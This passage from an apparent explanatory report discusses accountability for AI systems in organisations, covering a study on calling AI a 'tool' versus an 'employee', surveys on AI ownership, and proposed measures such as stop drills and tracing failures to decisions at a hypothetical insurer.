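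The closest recent evidence on generative AI comes from a 2026 experiment by Wiles, an economist at Boston University, and researchers at the consulting firm BCG. They gave managers identical drafts, described as the work of either an AI "tool" or an AI "employee". Among managers whose organisations already listed AI on their organisation charts, those told the draft came from an "employee" caught 16% fewer errors and made 44% more requests for further review. The "employee" label also shifted perceived accountability from these managers to the AI system. It had little apparent effect on other managers.

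These results are consistent with the older finding that people check less when they feel less accountable, but they don't show that the loss of accountability caused the missed errors. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, describes a possible mechanism called diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task with another person or an automated system feel less responsible for it. Managers might equally have missed the errors because they trusted an "employee" to produce better work.

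The subgroup was also small. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, reports that 23% of the 1,261 HR and finance managers surveyed said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart. The experiment then divided these managers, about 290 people, between different versions of the draft. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different figures for the study, with 18% fewer errors found and a fall of nine percentage points in the accountability that managers assigned to individuals.

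A more direct test, the preregistered trial *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is under way and due to end in December 2027. It varies people's accountability for errors made by an AI forecasting tool. For now, the best-supported approach is to tell reviewers in advance that they will answer for the accuracy of their decisions, then measure whether they catch more faults.

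### How many organisations have an owner?

Surveys suggest that responsibility for AI is often unclear. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK by Asana, which sells work-management software. A third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. The article also cites a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, which found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI.

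The two figures measure different things. A company may have a capable owner for every system without having a chief AI officer, and staff such as the claims team may not know about the officer if there is one. Asana's question is more relevant when a system fails, although Asana sells software that customers have more reason to buy if responsibilities seem confused.

People are more confident about their own responsibility. ITPro reports that in Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, 86% of the AI users surveyed said they treated AI output as a starting point and remained responsible for their thinking. Microsoft sells AI tools, so it may have an interest in this result. It is also much easier for people to say they remain responsible than to explain a particular decision when asked.

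### Measuring whether owners can act

An organisation can measure ownership directly. The first measure is the share of AI systems with an owner able to stop them. Suppose the insurer has 50 AI systems:

| Test | Systems that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists an owner | 46 | 92% |
| That person still works there and knows the system is theirs | 38 | 76% |
| They have permission to stop it without asking anyone else | 30 | 60% |
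| They stopped it successfully in a drill | 24 | 48% |

A report to the board could truthfully give 92% or 48%, but 48% is much more useful. The insurer should also report separately on systems that make important decisions, since the 24 successes might all be transcription tools.

The second measure is how long it takes to stop the system in a stop drill. A tester reports an invented fault to the owner without warning and starts a clock. The clock should stop when the system's last action takes effect, not when someone presses the button, because payments may still be waiting in a queue. To run the drill on a live system, the insurer needs a backup process ready first. It can instead use a copy of the system with the same permissions and contacts.

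The time taken to stop an agent matters because it keeps making decisions while people look for its owner. An agent that decides 20,000 claims a month around the clock makes about 28 decisions an hour. If stopping it took fifteen minutes, it would make about seven more. If the owner were away for a 60-hour weekend and had no deputy, it would make nearly 1,700. Some drills should take place at night, at weekends and during the owner's holidays, and the insurer should report the slowest time as well as the median. Even if ten drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence.

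A drill tests whether the owner can stop the system, but she may hesitate in a real incident if stopping it would mean missing a sales target. The insurer can look for signs of this by recording how long past owners waited to stop a system after the first credible warning, and whether anyone criticised those who stopped a system that turned out to be sound.

The third measure is the share of known failures that the organisation traced to a decision and that led to a recorded consequence. Suppose the insurer learns of 40 serious failures in a year. It traces 32 of them to a particular decision, someone explains 20 of those to a forum such as the risk committee, and 12 lead to a recorded consequence. The share is 12 out of 40, or 30%. A consequence could be a penalty, compensation from a budget the manager controls, or the loss of her authority to run the system. The insurer should record improvements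 to the system separately, since software can be fixed without anyone answering for the failure.

This measure would be a dangerous target, because the easiest way to raise it is to blame a reviewer for every failure. The insurer should therefore record what kind of decision it traced each failure to. If 28 of the 32 were reviewers' approvals and only four were decisions about design, staffing or limits, the reviewers may have been careless, or investigators may have stopped at the first signature they found. An independent investigator can find out which by checking, in a sample of the 28, whether each reviewer had the documents, time and authority to decide differently.
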